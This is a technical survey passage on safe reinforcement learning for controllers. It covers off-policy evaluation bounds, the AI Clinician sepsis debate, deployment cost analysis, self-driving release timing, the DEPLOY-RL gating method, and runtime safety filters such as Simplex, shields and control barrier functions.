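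The experiments used Mountain Car, where the old policy acted at random, and CliffWorld, where a moving point has to get past several cliffs to a goal. The true return for each task came from a million simulated episodes. Both the model-based method and a hybrid reached a tight bound with fewer records than methods based on weights alone. As intended, the bounds were too high in roughly 5% of cases or fewer, except with extremely little data, such as two records.

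The hybrid, called a doubly robust estimator, starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct its errors. If the model is accurate, the corrections are small, so large weights add less error to the estimate. If the model is wrong, the corrections still move the estimate toward the true value as data accumulate.

A purely model-based bound has no such protection. In CliffWorld, the researchers deliberately fitted a model that used the squares and cubes of positions and speeds but left out the linear terms, although the true motion was linear. The bound converged to a wrong value, and more data did not correct it. Bootstrapping cannot reveal this error because all 2,000 models share it. In this case the bound was too low, which would only delay deployment, but a bound that was too high would allow a bad policy to be approved.

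Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, used these estimators during training to test whether a policy was ready. In each round, their program received 300 Mountain Car records from a mediocre controller, trained a new policy on 20 of them and used the other 280 to compute a lower bound on that policy's average return. It stopped when the bound exceeded the old controller's average return, or after ten rounds. For a policy trained with Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, the model-based and hybrid bounds passed this threshold in round four, after 1,200 records. The bound based on weights alone never passed it, although the policy was better than the old controller.

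The program uses new test records in every round, which keeps each test valid on its own. But it stops at the first pass, and a policy that is no better than the old one has up to a 5% chance of passing each time. Over ten independent rounds, the chance of approving such a policy can reach about 40%. An engineer who plans ten tests can keep that chance to at most 5% by running each at an error rate of 0.5%, which requires more data.

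The best estimator depends on the task. A follow-up paper, *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024), added a pendulum task that was easy to model. For one learning method, the average error of the bound was 602 points with weights alone, 307 with the hybrid and 25 with a learned model. All three estimators rely on bootstrapping. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) shows that bootstrapping gives correct intervals only if there are enough records and they cover enough of what the new policy would do.

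### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

These methods train a policy first and then look for evidence that it is better. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, build the caution into the training. Their algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. Wherever the count $N(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy has to copy the old one:

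$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge .$$

Suppose doctors treating a condition choose a low dose 60% of the time, a medium dose 30% and a high dose 10%, and the records contain too few high doses to judge their effect. The new policy must keep giving the high dose 10% of the time, but it can move the other 90% to whichever of the low and medium doses did better. A variant may also give the high dose less often, but never more often. This variant has no proof of safety, but in experiments it was usually safer and performed better than the stricter rule.

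Laroche and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 25 squares in which a move goes the intended way 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets and trained a policy on each with every method they compared. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of policies were disastrous, sometimes even with large data sets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice, so one lucky outcome could make them look excellent. With Laroche and colleagues' method, even the worst 1% of policies were almost always at least as good as the old policy.

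On a simulated helicopter, a neural-network version of the method beat the old policy on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did so in the worst 10% of runs. Ordinary learning from the same records did worse than the old policy on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score.

In the 25-square grid, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of around 5 to 20, far below what the theory requires. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the formula they start from requires about 8 million records of each action in each state to rule out a loss of more than 0.1 with 95% confidence. The good results are therefore experimental evidence, and the proof adds little support for them at this scale.

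The method scales better to long tasks than methods based on weights. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that weight-based methods can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer, whereas their error bound grows only in proportion to the planning horizon. But the algorithm needs to know the old policy, which hospital records do not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the proofs to an old policy estimated from the records, for problems with a finite number of states.

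Copying the old policy also copies its faults. If doctors respond badly to a rare emergency, the new policy will respond just as badly, because it has few records of such emergencies to learn from.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Setting records aside for a single test wastes data when improvements are small and noise is large. The policy that looks best on the training half may not look best on the testing half, so the chosen policy often fails its test even though the full data set would have supported a good one. The alternative is to test every candidate on all the data and widen the confidence intervals to allow for the number of tests. With 1,000 candidates and one outcome, a standard correction needs about three times as many records as a test of one candidate.

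*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a compromise between these two. Its method, "safe noisy policy learning", adds random noise when it selects a shortlist of policies from the full data set, so no single record has much influence on which policies make the list. This limits how far the selection can exploit chance patterns in the data, and the method widens the confidence bounds for the shortlisted policies by a matching amount. The technique comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to prevent published statistics from revealing facts about individuals.

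SNPL also treats harm separately from reward. The user names a goal to improve and one or more guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get worse by more than a set percentage. SNPL returns a policy that breaks any guardrail with probability at most $\alpha$, which the user chooses. On data about text messages from a large technology company, it found policies that satisfied the guardrails up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantee, and its gains in the goal were up to 150% larger.

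For controllers, the theory's restrictions matter more than these gains. It covers only single decisions that do not affect later situations, and it assumes an experiment in which every option had a known minimum chance of being selected. A company can randomise its text messages this way, but a hospital's ordinary treatment records do not come from such an experiment.

### The sepsis treatment policy

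The best-known attempt to judge a medical policy from records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients receive these treatments when their blood pressure stays low, but doctors still disagree about the right balance between them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains this disagreement and describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept. More than 40% of patients who reach septic shock die in hospital.

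The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones and fell as the difference grew. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar comparison for another learned sepsis policy. This pattern looks like strong evidence that the recommendations save lives.

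But a harmful policy can produce the same pattern. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no vasopressor, and 5% of them die. The other 300 are severely ill and receive the drug, and 40% of them die. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the treatment of the first group, where 5% died, and differs from the treatment of the second, where 40% died. If 60% of the severely ill would die without the drug, adopting this policy would raise total deaths from 155 to 215. The policy looks good only because doctors gave the drug to the sicker patients.

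Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised this objection in 2018. They showed that policies nobody would want to use, including one that picks doses at random, can produce similar curves.

Importance weighting does not solve the problem if the records leave out something the doctors saw. Suppose severity is missing from the data in the example. All 1,000 patients then look alike, and doctors appear to have withheld the drug from a random 70% of them. The weighted estimate of survival under a policy of never treating is 95%, but the true figure is 78.5%, which is worse than the doctors' 84.5%. More records of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

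If the records do include severity, they show that no severely ill patient went untreated. The plain weighted estimate counts those patients as zeros and is 66.5%, which is too low but safe. Dividing by the sum of the weights, the usual way to limit the effect of large weights, raises the estimate back to 95%, because only the mildly ill patients then count in the calculation.

Komorowski's group had checked its policy against records from a second set of patients, which were not used in training. This protects against a policy that suited the training data by luck, but not against the bias in the example, since doctors in other hospitals also give more drugs to sicker patients. Komorowski himself co-authored the guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare that Gottesman and colleagues published in 2019, which recommend asking whether the program had all the information that influenced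 the doctors and how many records support the estimate.

Better estimators can still produce conflicting results. Abdelwahed and colleagues trained a different sepsis policy on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and applied their three lower bounds to it. The hybrid bound rose above the doctors' average return, which by their rule meant that the policy was ready, but the bound based on weights did not. The model-based bound showed no improvement during training because the model could not capture how patients' conditions change. The policy's true return was unknown, so the researchers could not check the bounds against it. They also had too few records for a fresh test set in each round, so they reused one, which weakens the case for the bound that passed. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) likewise describes evaluating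 such policies as a severe challenge.

The AI Clinician's developers have since studied how doctors respond to its advice in simulated cases. Those studies can show whether doctors notice a dangerous recommendation, but not whether following the advice saves lives. That would require a trial that randomly assigns real patients to treatment with or without the advice, so that how ill a patient is does not affect which of the two they receive.

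## Deciding whether to deploy, train further or use a fallback

An engineer can use trials, stress tests or old records to estimate how often a controller will fail. Whether that is too often depends on how much damage a failure would do and on what would run the machine until the controller is deployed. The substitute is usually a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted but does the job less well.

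### Comparing expected costs

Let $p$ be the probability of a failure on any one day, $c$ the daily running cost and $D$ the cost of one failure. With $L$ for the learned controller and $F$ for the fallback, the learned controller is cheaper on average if

$$(p_L-p_F)\,D < c_F-c_L .$$

The left side is the extra damage per day, and the right side is the daily saving.

In an invented example, a plant's fallback controller never fails but costs 2,000 a day more to run than the learned controller, and each failure of the learned controller costs 5 million. The two cost the same on average if the learned controller fails once in 2,500 days, because 2,000 divided by 5 million is 0.0004. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per day, failures would cost 5,000 a day on average, so the plant should not deploy the learned controller yet. At 1 in 10,000, failures would cost 500 a day, and the learned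 controller would save 1,500 a day compared with the fallback.

By the rule of three, showing that the daily probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated days without a failure, or 82 years of operation. For the decision to deploy, 7,500 days are enough, because the plant gains from deployment at any probability below 1 in 2,500. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 days has a 47% chance of passing the shorter test and a 5% chance of passing the longer one.

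Earlier evidence can shorten the test further. Suppose the engineers consider daily failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely and rule out all others. The learned controller's failures would cost 2,750 a day on average, so the fallback should run. After 3,000 simulated days without a failure, the engineers can be 94% confident in the lower rate. The expected cost of failures drops to about 780 a day, and the learned controller should take over. This result depends on the accuracy of the starting guesses and the simulator.

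The value of more training depends on how good the controller already is. Suppose another 30 days of training would cost 60,000 and reduce the failure probability to 1 in 10,000. If the probability is now 1 in 1,000, the plant should be running on the fallback anyway, so the delay costs nothing extra, and the later saving of 1,500 a day repays the training in 40 days. If the probability is already 1 in 5,000, the controller could be saving 1,000 a day. Waiting 30 days to deploy it then loses 30,000 in addition to the cost of training, and the improved controller would take 180 days to recover both because it saves only 500 a day more than the present one. The plant could avoid losing the 30,000 by running the present version while a new one trains in a simulator, although the new version would need its own tests.

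Operators also have to decide when to withdraw a deployed controller that starts to fail. For critical uses, Kuang and Leung propose withdrawing a controller after a fixed total number of failures, instead of waiting for several in a row. A controller that fails in one trial out of 100 reaches two failures after 200 trials on average, but two consecutive failures only after about 10,100. Even an excellent controller eventually reaches a fixed total, however, so it makes more sense to count the failures within a set period.

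### When a fixed limit should replace the sum

The comparison requires a price for failure, and people rarely agree on the price of an explosion that kills someone. If failure in the example cost 50 million instead of 5 million, the break-even point would be one failure in 25,000 days, and the test would take ten times as long. An engineer therefore has to justify the price to within a factor of ten to justify the decision.

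An average is also of little use to a company that a loss of 5 million would bankrupt, because the company would not be there to collect the later savings. At the break-even failure rate of 1 in 2,500, the plant has a 77% chance of at least one failure in ten years. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still 31%.

The people at risk are often not the ones who save the money. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may well reject it even though it saves 900 lives overall. They add that courts judge the particular case, so a driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use lives saved elsewhere as a defence. Regulators also apply tests other than net lives saved. The prevailing test in the United States and the European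 Union is the absence of unreasonable risk, while in the United Kingdom the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

In all these cases, the operator should first set a maximum failure probability, then rule out every controller that has not met it and compare costs only among the rest. This applies the constrained form of the problem to the choice between finished controllers.

### The cost of waiting

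A limit on the new controller's failures doesn't account for the failures of whatever it would replace. The plant's fallback was safe, so delaying deployment cost only money. On the road, the existing controller is a human driver, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model, from the research institute RAND, of how many deaths delay could cause. It estimates yearly deaths with and without automated cars. The user has to supply assumptions about traffic growth, the future safety of ordinary cars, how fast automated cars spread, how they change the demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded.

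*The Enemy of Good*, a companion report by Kalra and Groves, uses the model to compare releasing cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they tried. In the long term, waiting never produced fewer deaths and in some cases cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

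| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | by 2035 | at release |
| 80% of all miles | by 2060 | by 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early, imperfect cars account for very few of the 1.1 million lives saved. If cars that are 10% safer took over 1% of traffic, they would prevent about 37 of 37,000 deaths a year. Most of the gain comes decades later, because an earlier start puts more people in improved cars sooner. The result therefore depends on the assumptions that adoption is slow and cannot begin until the cars go on sale, and that the cars improve mainly by driving a great deal on public roads. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting could do about as well if cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but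 called that condition implausible.

Events since then have weakened the second assumption. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police. Yet The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts the fleet at roughly 3,000 cars, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles.

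An improvement far greater than 10% thus came long before widespread deployment. This suggests that Kalra and Groves, in choosing between general sale and waiting, left out the good alternative of releasing a small fleet gradually. The improvement took years of driving on public roads, so it is not an argument for perfecting a car in the laboratory.

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for random variation in so small a count. Deaths alone are harder to judge. Philip Koopman told The New Republic that the cars would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how their death rate compares with that of human drivers.

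The 10% rule also has a practical problem, because nobody could tell when a self-driving car had met it. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. Showing a 10% improvement would take more than 40 billion. RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to establish that a car is safer than a human driver. A regulator could use injuries instead, which are far more common, but would then have to assume that deaths fall in proportion.

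Koopman and Widen doubt even the comparison with an average driver. That average includes drunk drivers, old cars and bad weather, while a new robotaxi may drive mostly on dry city streets. In Pennsylvania the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. A new car may also owe its record to automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The learned driver could then make the car more dangerous than a person would in the same vehicle, and the fleet would still beat the national average. (Waymo adjusts its benchmark for road type and location, which deals with part of this objection.)

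They also call it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones. This objection applies fully to cars released when they are worse than human drivers, and less to Kalra and Groves's proposal, which requires cars to be slightly safer than human drivers from the start. But a small margin leaves little room for error, and if a fleet shares one controller, a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before engineers withdrew it. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently.

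More traffic could also cancel a small safety improvement. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) quotes the journalist David Zipper, who warns that driverless cars may add trips or replace public transport. If cars are 10% safer per mile and people travel 12% further in them, deaths rise slightly, because 0.9 × 1.12 is just over 1. If cars are 90% safer, traffic would have to grow tenfold to cancel the improvement. Users of the RAND model can enter such growth, so the disagreement is about how much growth is realistic.

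*Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) argues that claims about the lives driverless cars would save draw attention away from other ways to make roads safer. Roundabouts and enforced speed limits are available now, so a regulator should not count lives that these cheaper measures would have saved anyway as a benefit of early release.

Kalra thought the right time to release self-driving cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend release at the first measurable advantage, because a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

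The argument applies to a plant or a hospital only if the present controller is doing harm that the learned one would prevent, and there is evidence that it would. If a tolerable fallback exists, the operator can use it until the evidence for the learned controller is good enough.

### A deployment contract with three outcomes

DEPLOY-RL, which Jang and colleagues tested on simulated industrial processes, is a method for deciding whether to deploy a controller, train it further or use a fallback. The operator first writes a deployment contract that specifies the expected distribution of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon$ (0.05 by default), an error level $\alpha$ for the decision (0.10 by default), and a fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressed, for example by noisy sensors or delayed actuators.

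The fallback is a standard industrial controller. A PID controller bases its correction on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, and robust MPC leaves a margin for errors in that model.

Each condition $x$ gets a score:

$$f(x) = 1 - \big(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR} + 0.2\,t/H\big)$$

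Here $v$ is the rate of constraint violations, CVaR measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and $t/H$ is the process's recovery time as a share of the episode. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A violation rate of 20% lowers the score by only 0.1, so a controller can break its constraints fairly often and still pass. This may be reasonable if a violation means damp paper, but an operator who fears an explosion would need a different definition of failure.

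The program then searches for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and conditions where it fails. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score $\mu(x)$ of an untested condition and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction. The next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

$$a(x) = -\,|\mu(x)-0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x),$$

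after rescaling the terms. The first term favours conditions near the boundary, and the second favours poorly understood ones. The weight $w(x)$ is higher for conditions that are common under the contract. The program raises $\gamma$ from 0.5 toward 2 as it goes, so the search starts broadly and then concentrates on conditions that matter to the decision.

A neural network takes a summary of the search results and produces a risk score $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. The share of failures in the search can't be used as the failure rate in service, because the search is designed to find failures.

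### The conformal upper bound

The network's score can be wrong, so DEPLOY-RL adds a safety margin to it. The margin is set by conformal risk control, which uses the network's errors on cases with known answers to limit its errors on a new case.

Jang and colleagues trained about 500 other policies for this, using 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. They ran each under fresh conditions drawn from the contract and gave it the label $y = 1$ if it failed in more than 5% of them, and $y = 0$ otherwise. The network's error on a policy is

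$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p).$$

A safe policy always has an error of zero, and an unsafe one has a large error if the network rated it safe. The program sorts the 500 errors from smallest to largest, takes the 451st as $q$, and computes the upper bound $\hat p^U = \hat p + q$. There are three possible outcomes:

- Deploy, if $\hat p^U \le 0.05$.
- No-Deploy, if $\hat p > 0.05$.
- Abstain, if $\hat p$ is low enough but $\hat p^U$ is not.

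The fallback runs the plant unless the outcome is Deploy. After a No-Deploy, the sensible next step is to train the policy further or try a different design. After an abstention, the policy may already be good enough, so it makes more sense to gather better evidence first.

The proof is short. If the new policy comes from the same source as the other 500, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds $q$ at most 10% of the time. An unsafe policy can pass only if $\hat p \le 0.05 - q$. Its error is then at least $0.95 + q$, which is larger than $q$. Hence

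$$\Pr(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le 0.10 .$$

### Results on papermaking and a chemical plant

One test used a simulator of a paper mill with 18 sensors and 3 actuators. The controller had to keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. The other test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measurements, 12 adjustable variables and 21 kinds of disturbance.

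On average, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe (3.7% for paper and 5.1% for the chemical plant). This false go rate was 8.6% for the best competing gate in the main comparison, which used an ensemble of neural networks, and 29.4% for PPO policies with no gate. DEPLOY-RL gave a definite answer, Deploy or No-Deploy, for 88.6% of policies.

DEPLOY-RL's advantage is smaller against a gate based on Straddle, an older boundary-search method. When both were set to give a decision for 85% of policies, the false go rate was 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for Straddle. DEPLOY-RL needed 152 simulations per search and Straddle needed 185, so the claim that DEPLOY-RL halves the test effort holds only against weaker methods, which needed 280 to 320.

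Removing the option to abstain raised the false go rate the most, to 16.4%. The rate was 12.0% without the targeted search and 8.2% without the contract weights. But the fallbacks also had high false go rates, 11.2% for robust MPC and 22.3% for PID. An operator who abstains therefore still takes a risk, though a familiar one, and $p_F$ in the cost comparison is not zero.

### What the guarantee leaves open

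The 10% bound limits unsafe deployments as a share of all submitted policies, while the 4.4% result is their share of deployed policies. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 policies and the method deploys 300, of which 90 are unsafe. That is 9% of all policies, which satisfies the bound, but 30% of the deployed controllers are unsafe. The measured 4.4% is much lower, but it is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee. The competing gate, at 8.6%, also stayed within the bound.

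The bound also averages over policies, so it does not give the chance that one particular controller is safe. It holds only if the new policy is a typical product of the process that made the other 500. An engineer who trains 20 policies and submits the one with the best test score breaks this condition, unless each of the 500 was selected the same way.

The margin $q$ works almost like a switch. It is the 50th largest error among the 500 calibration policies, and only unsafe policies have errors above zero. If 50 or more unsafe policies have risk scores below 0.95, $q$ exceeds 0.05 and the method deploys nothing, however good the new policy is. If fewer than 50 policies are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the correction has no effect. The bound then holds trivially, because deploying every policy would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

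The network must therefore give nearly every unsafe policy a score close to 1. If it correctly estimated that an unsafe policy fails 8% of the time and gave it a score of 0.08, its error by this formula would be 0.92. So $\hat p$ has to be the network's confidence that the policy is unsafe, even though the decision rule compares it with a failure probability of 5%.

That 5% is also very permissive. If the plant in the invented example failed on 5% of days, failures would cost 250,000 a day, 125 times the break-even amount. A direct test also gives a stronger guarantee for a limit this loose. If the policy is tested in about 60 random conditions from the contract and never fails, the engineer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its failure probability is below 5%. With 152 simulations, the number DEPLOY-RL uses for its search, the engineer can allow two failures. A policy that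 fails in 5% of conditions then has less than a 2% chance of passing, and one that fails in 1% has an 80% chance of passing. This guarantee applies to the individual policy and does not require 500 others.

A stricter limit lengthens the calibration even more than the direct test. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, each of the 500 policies would need about 30,000 simulations to be labeled safe, or about 15 million in total. The targeted search does not reduce this number, because the labels must come from simulations run under ordinary random conditions.

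Neither method protects an operator who has described the conditions wrongly. DEPLOY-RL's false go rate was already 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%. At a difference of 30%, the rate was 19.4%. Regular recalibration under the new conditions lowered it to 9.2%, but someone has to notice the change first. Jang and colleagues recommend abstaining or recalibrating whenever the plant leaves the conditions in its contract. The controller may already be running by then, so the plant also needs a way to detect the change and hand control to the fallback in time.

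## Safety filters that override the controller while it runs

A safety filter checks each action that a learned controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the machine. If the filter works, a half-trained policy can waste time and money but cannot cause the harm the filter guards against. Engineers then have to show that the filter is sound, which is usually easier than showing that the policy has learned to behave safely.

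*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety system that took over from an unreliable controller, in this case a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

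The system did not need information about why the aircraft was diving. Engineers can therefore verify a filter once and keep it when the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the controller itself is safe, and treat the filter as an addition to that evidence.

### States that are safe now but not later

A filter that only forbids collisions acts too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The filter therefore has to keep the system inside a control invariant set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system in the set. Filters differ mainly in how engineers find this set and in what happens when a proposed action would take the system out of it.

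### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture is the simplest kind of filter to describe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. It combines an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them:

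1. The untrusted controller reads the state of the system and proposes an action.
2. The decision module checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes through. If not, the fallback takes over.
4. When the system is safe and stable again, the decision module can hand control back.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes returning control to the learned controller, but Phan, Grosu and colleagues say in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control forever. The operator would then lose every later benefit of the learned controller after one bad proposal. Their version retrains the neural network while the fallback is in control, then hands control back.

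The arrangement is safe only if its fallback is safe. Traditionally, engineers have to prove this in advance, which is hard if the fallback is a neural network or a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace this proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, F-16s flown by neural networks provably avoided colliding with others in their group, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

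*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies this kind of override to a controller that is still learning on the real machine. A verified controller based on a physical model takes over when the learner becomes unsafe and also corrects what the learner learns. The safety guarantee is meant to hold even if the learner never converges. The experiments used a cart-pole and a real four-legged robot.

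### Shields computed from a model

Simplex switches the whole machine to another controller, whereas a shield changes only the unsafe action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learner must save heating energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

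The shield comes from the following steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always below 100".
2. They add a rough model of what the system can do. For the tank, this is just the limits on the flows.
3. A program turns the rules and the model into a game. The environment picks any flow that the model allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if it breaks a rule.
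4. The program finds every situation from which the controller can avoid losing forever. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of these situations.

The game that models the tank has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

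A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct unsafe actions after the learner chooses them. A shield that corrects actions has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe ones, even if the learner was penalized for each correction.

In a simulated drive around a block, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the experiment ended. In the tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

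The guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows. If the system does something the model rules out, the controller automatically wins the game. Without that rule, the program would have to plan for every imaginable event and would find no safe action. But the rule also means that the proof doesn't cover a tank that springs a leak of 2 litres per second if the model rules out such a leak.

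### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so many filters for vehicles and robots use a formula instead of a list of states. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts an action $u$ if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer picks. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

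Take a car driving toward a wall at speed $v$, with the wall at distance $d$. If its strongest braking is $b$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. The spare distance can serve as the barrier function:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With acceleration $u$, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $\dot h = -v - vu/b$. Putting this into the inequality and solving for $u$ gives

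$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 metres per second with $b = 8$ and $\alpha = 1$, the car needs 25 metres to stop, and the limits are as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | +8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the wall is 35 metres away, the filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. If the policy already commands braking at 5 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

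When an action has several components, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which is called projection. The inequality is often linear in the action, so it can be written as $a^\top u \ge c$. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the solution for an action that violates it:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u + \frac{c - a^\top u}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a .$$

This is the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality. If a robot walks diagonally toward a pillar, the correction reduces its speed toward the pillar and leaves its sideways motion unchanged. The formula also takes almost no time to compute, which matters when thousands of simulated robots train at once.

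The inequality applies at a single instant, but a digital controller holds each action for a short time, which introduces an error. For a simplified system whose velocity the controller sets directly, Yang and colleagues proved that this error shrinks to zero as the time steps get shorter, and they consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder. For their walking robot, they based $h$ only on the distance between the body and the obstacle and ignored most of the joints.

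### A reactor policy that had levelled off

An experiment on a simulated chemical reactor shows how much a filter can improve a policy whose training curve has flattened. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, trained controllers to keep the reactor's temperature between 345 and 355 kelvin by changing the coolant's temperature. They first computed the largest control invariant set, which excludes states where the reactant's concentration is so far from its normal range that no coolant temperature can prevent a later violation.

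Twenty policies, each trained for 10,000 episodes, left the safe set in 8.42% of test episodes on average, although their average return had reached a plateau. The best policy did so in 0.02% of episodes and the worst in 13.90%. Training for five times as long reduced the average only to 4.84%.

Bo and colleagues then put a safety supervisor between one policy and the reactor. The supervisor uses a model to predict the next state. If this state lies outside the set, the supervisor trains the policy on the predicted mistake and has it choose another action. If a fixed number of attempts fail, the supervisor takes a safe action from a backup table. The reactor stayed inside the set for all 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each.

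The retraining also improved the policy itself. With the supervisor off, the policy's failure rate fell from 7.91% of episodes before this period to 0.02% afterwards. The supervisor remained useful because the policy still failed in two of every 10,000 episodes.

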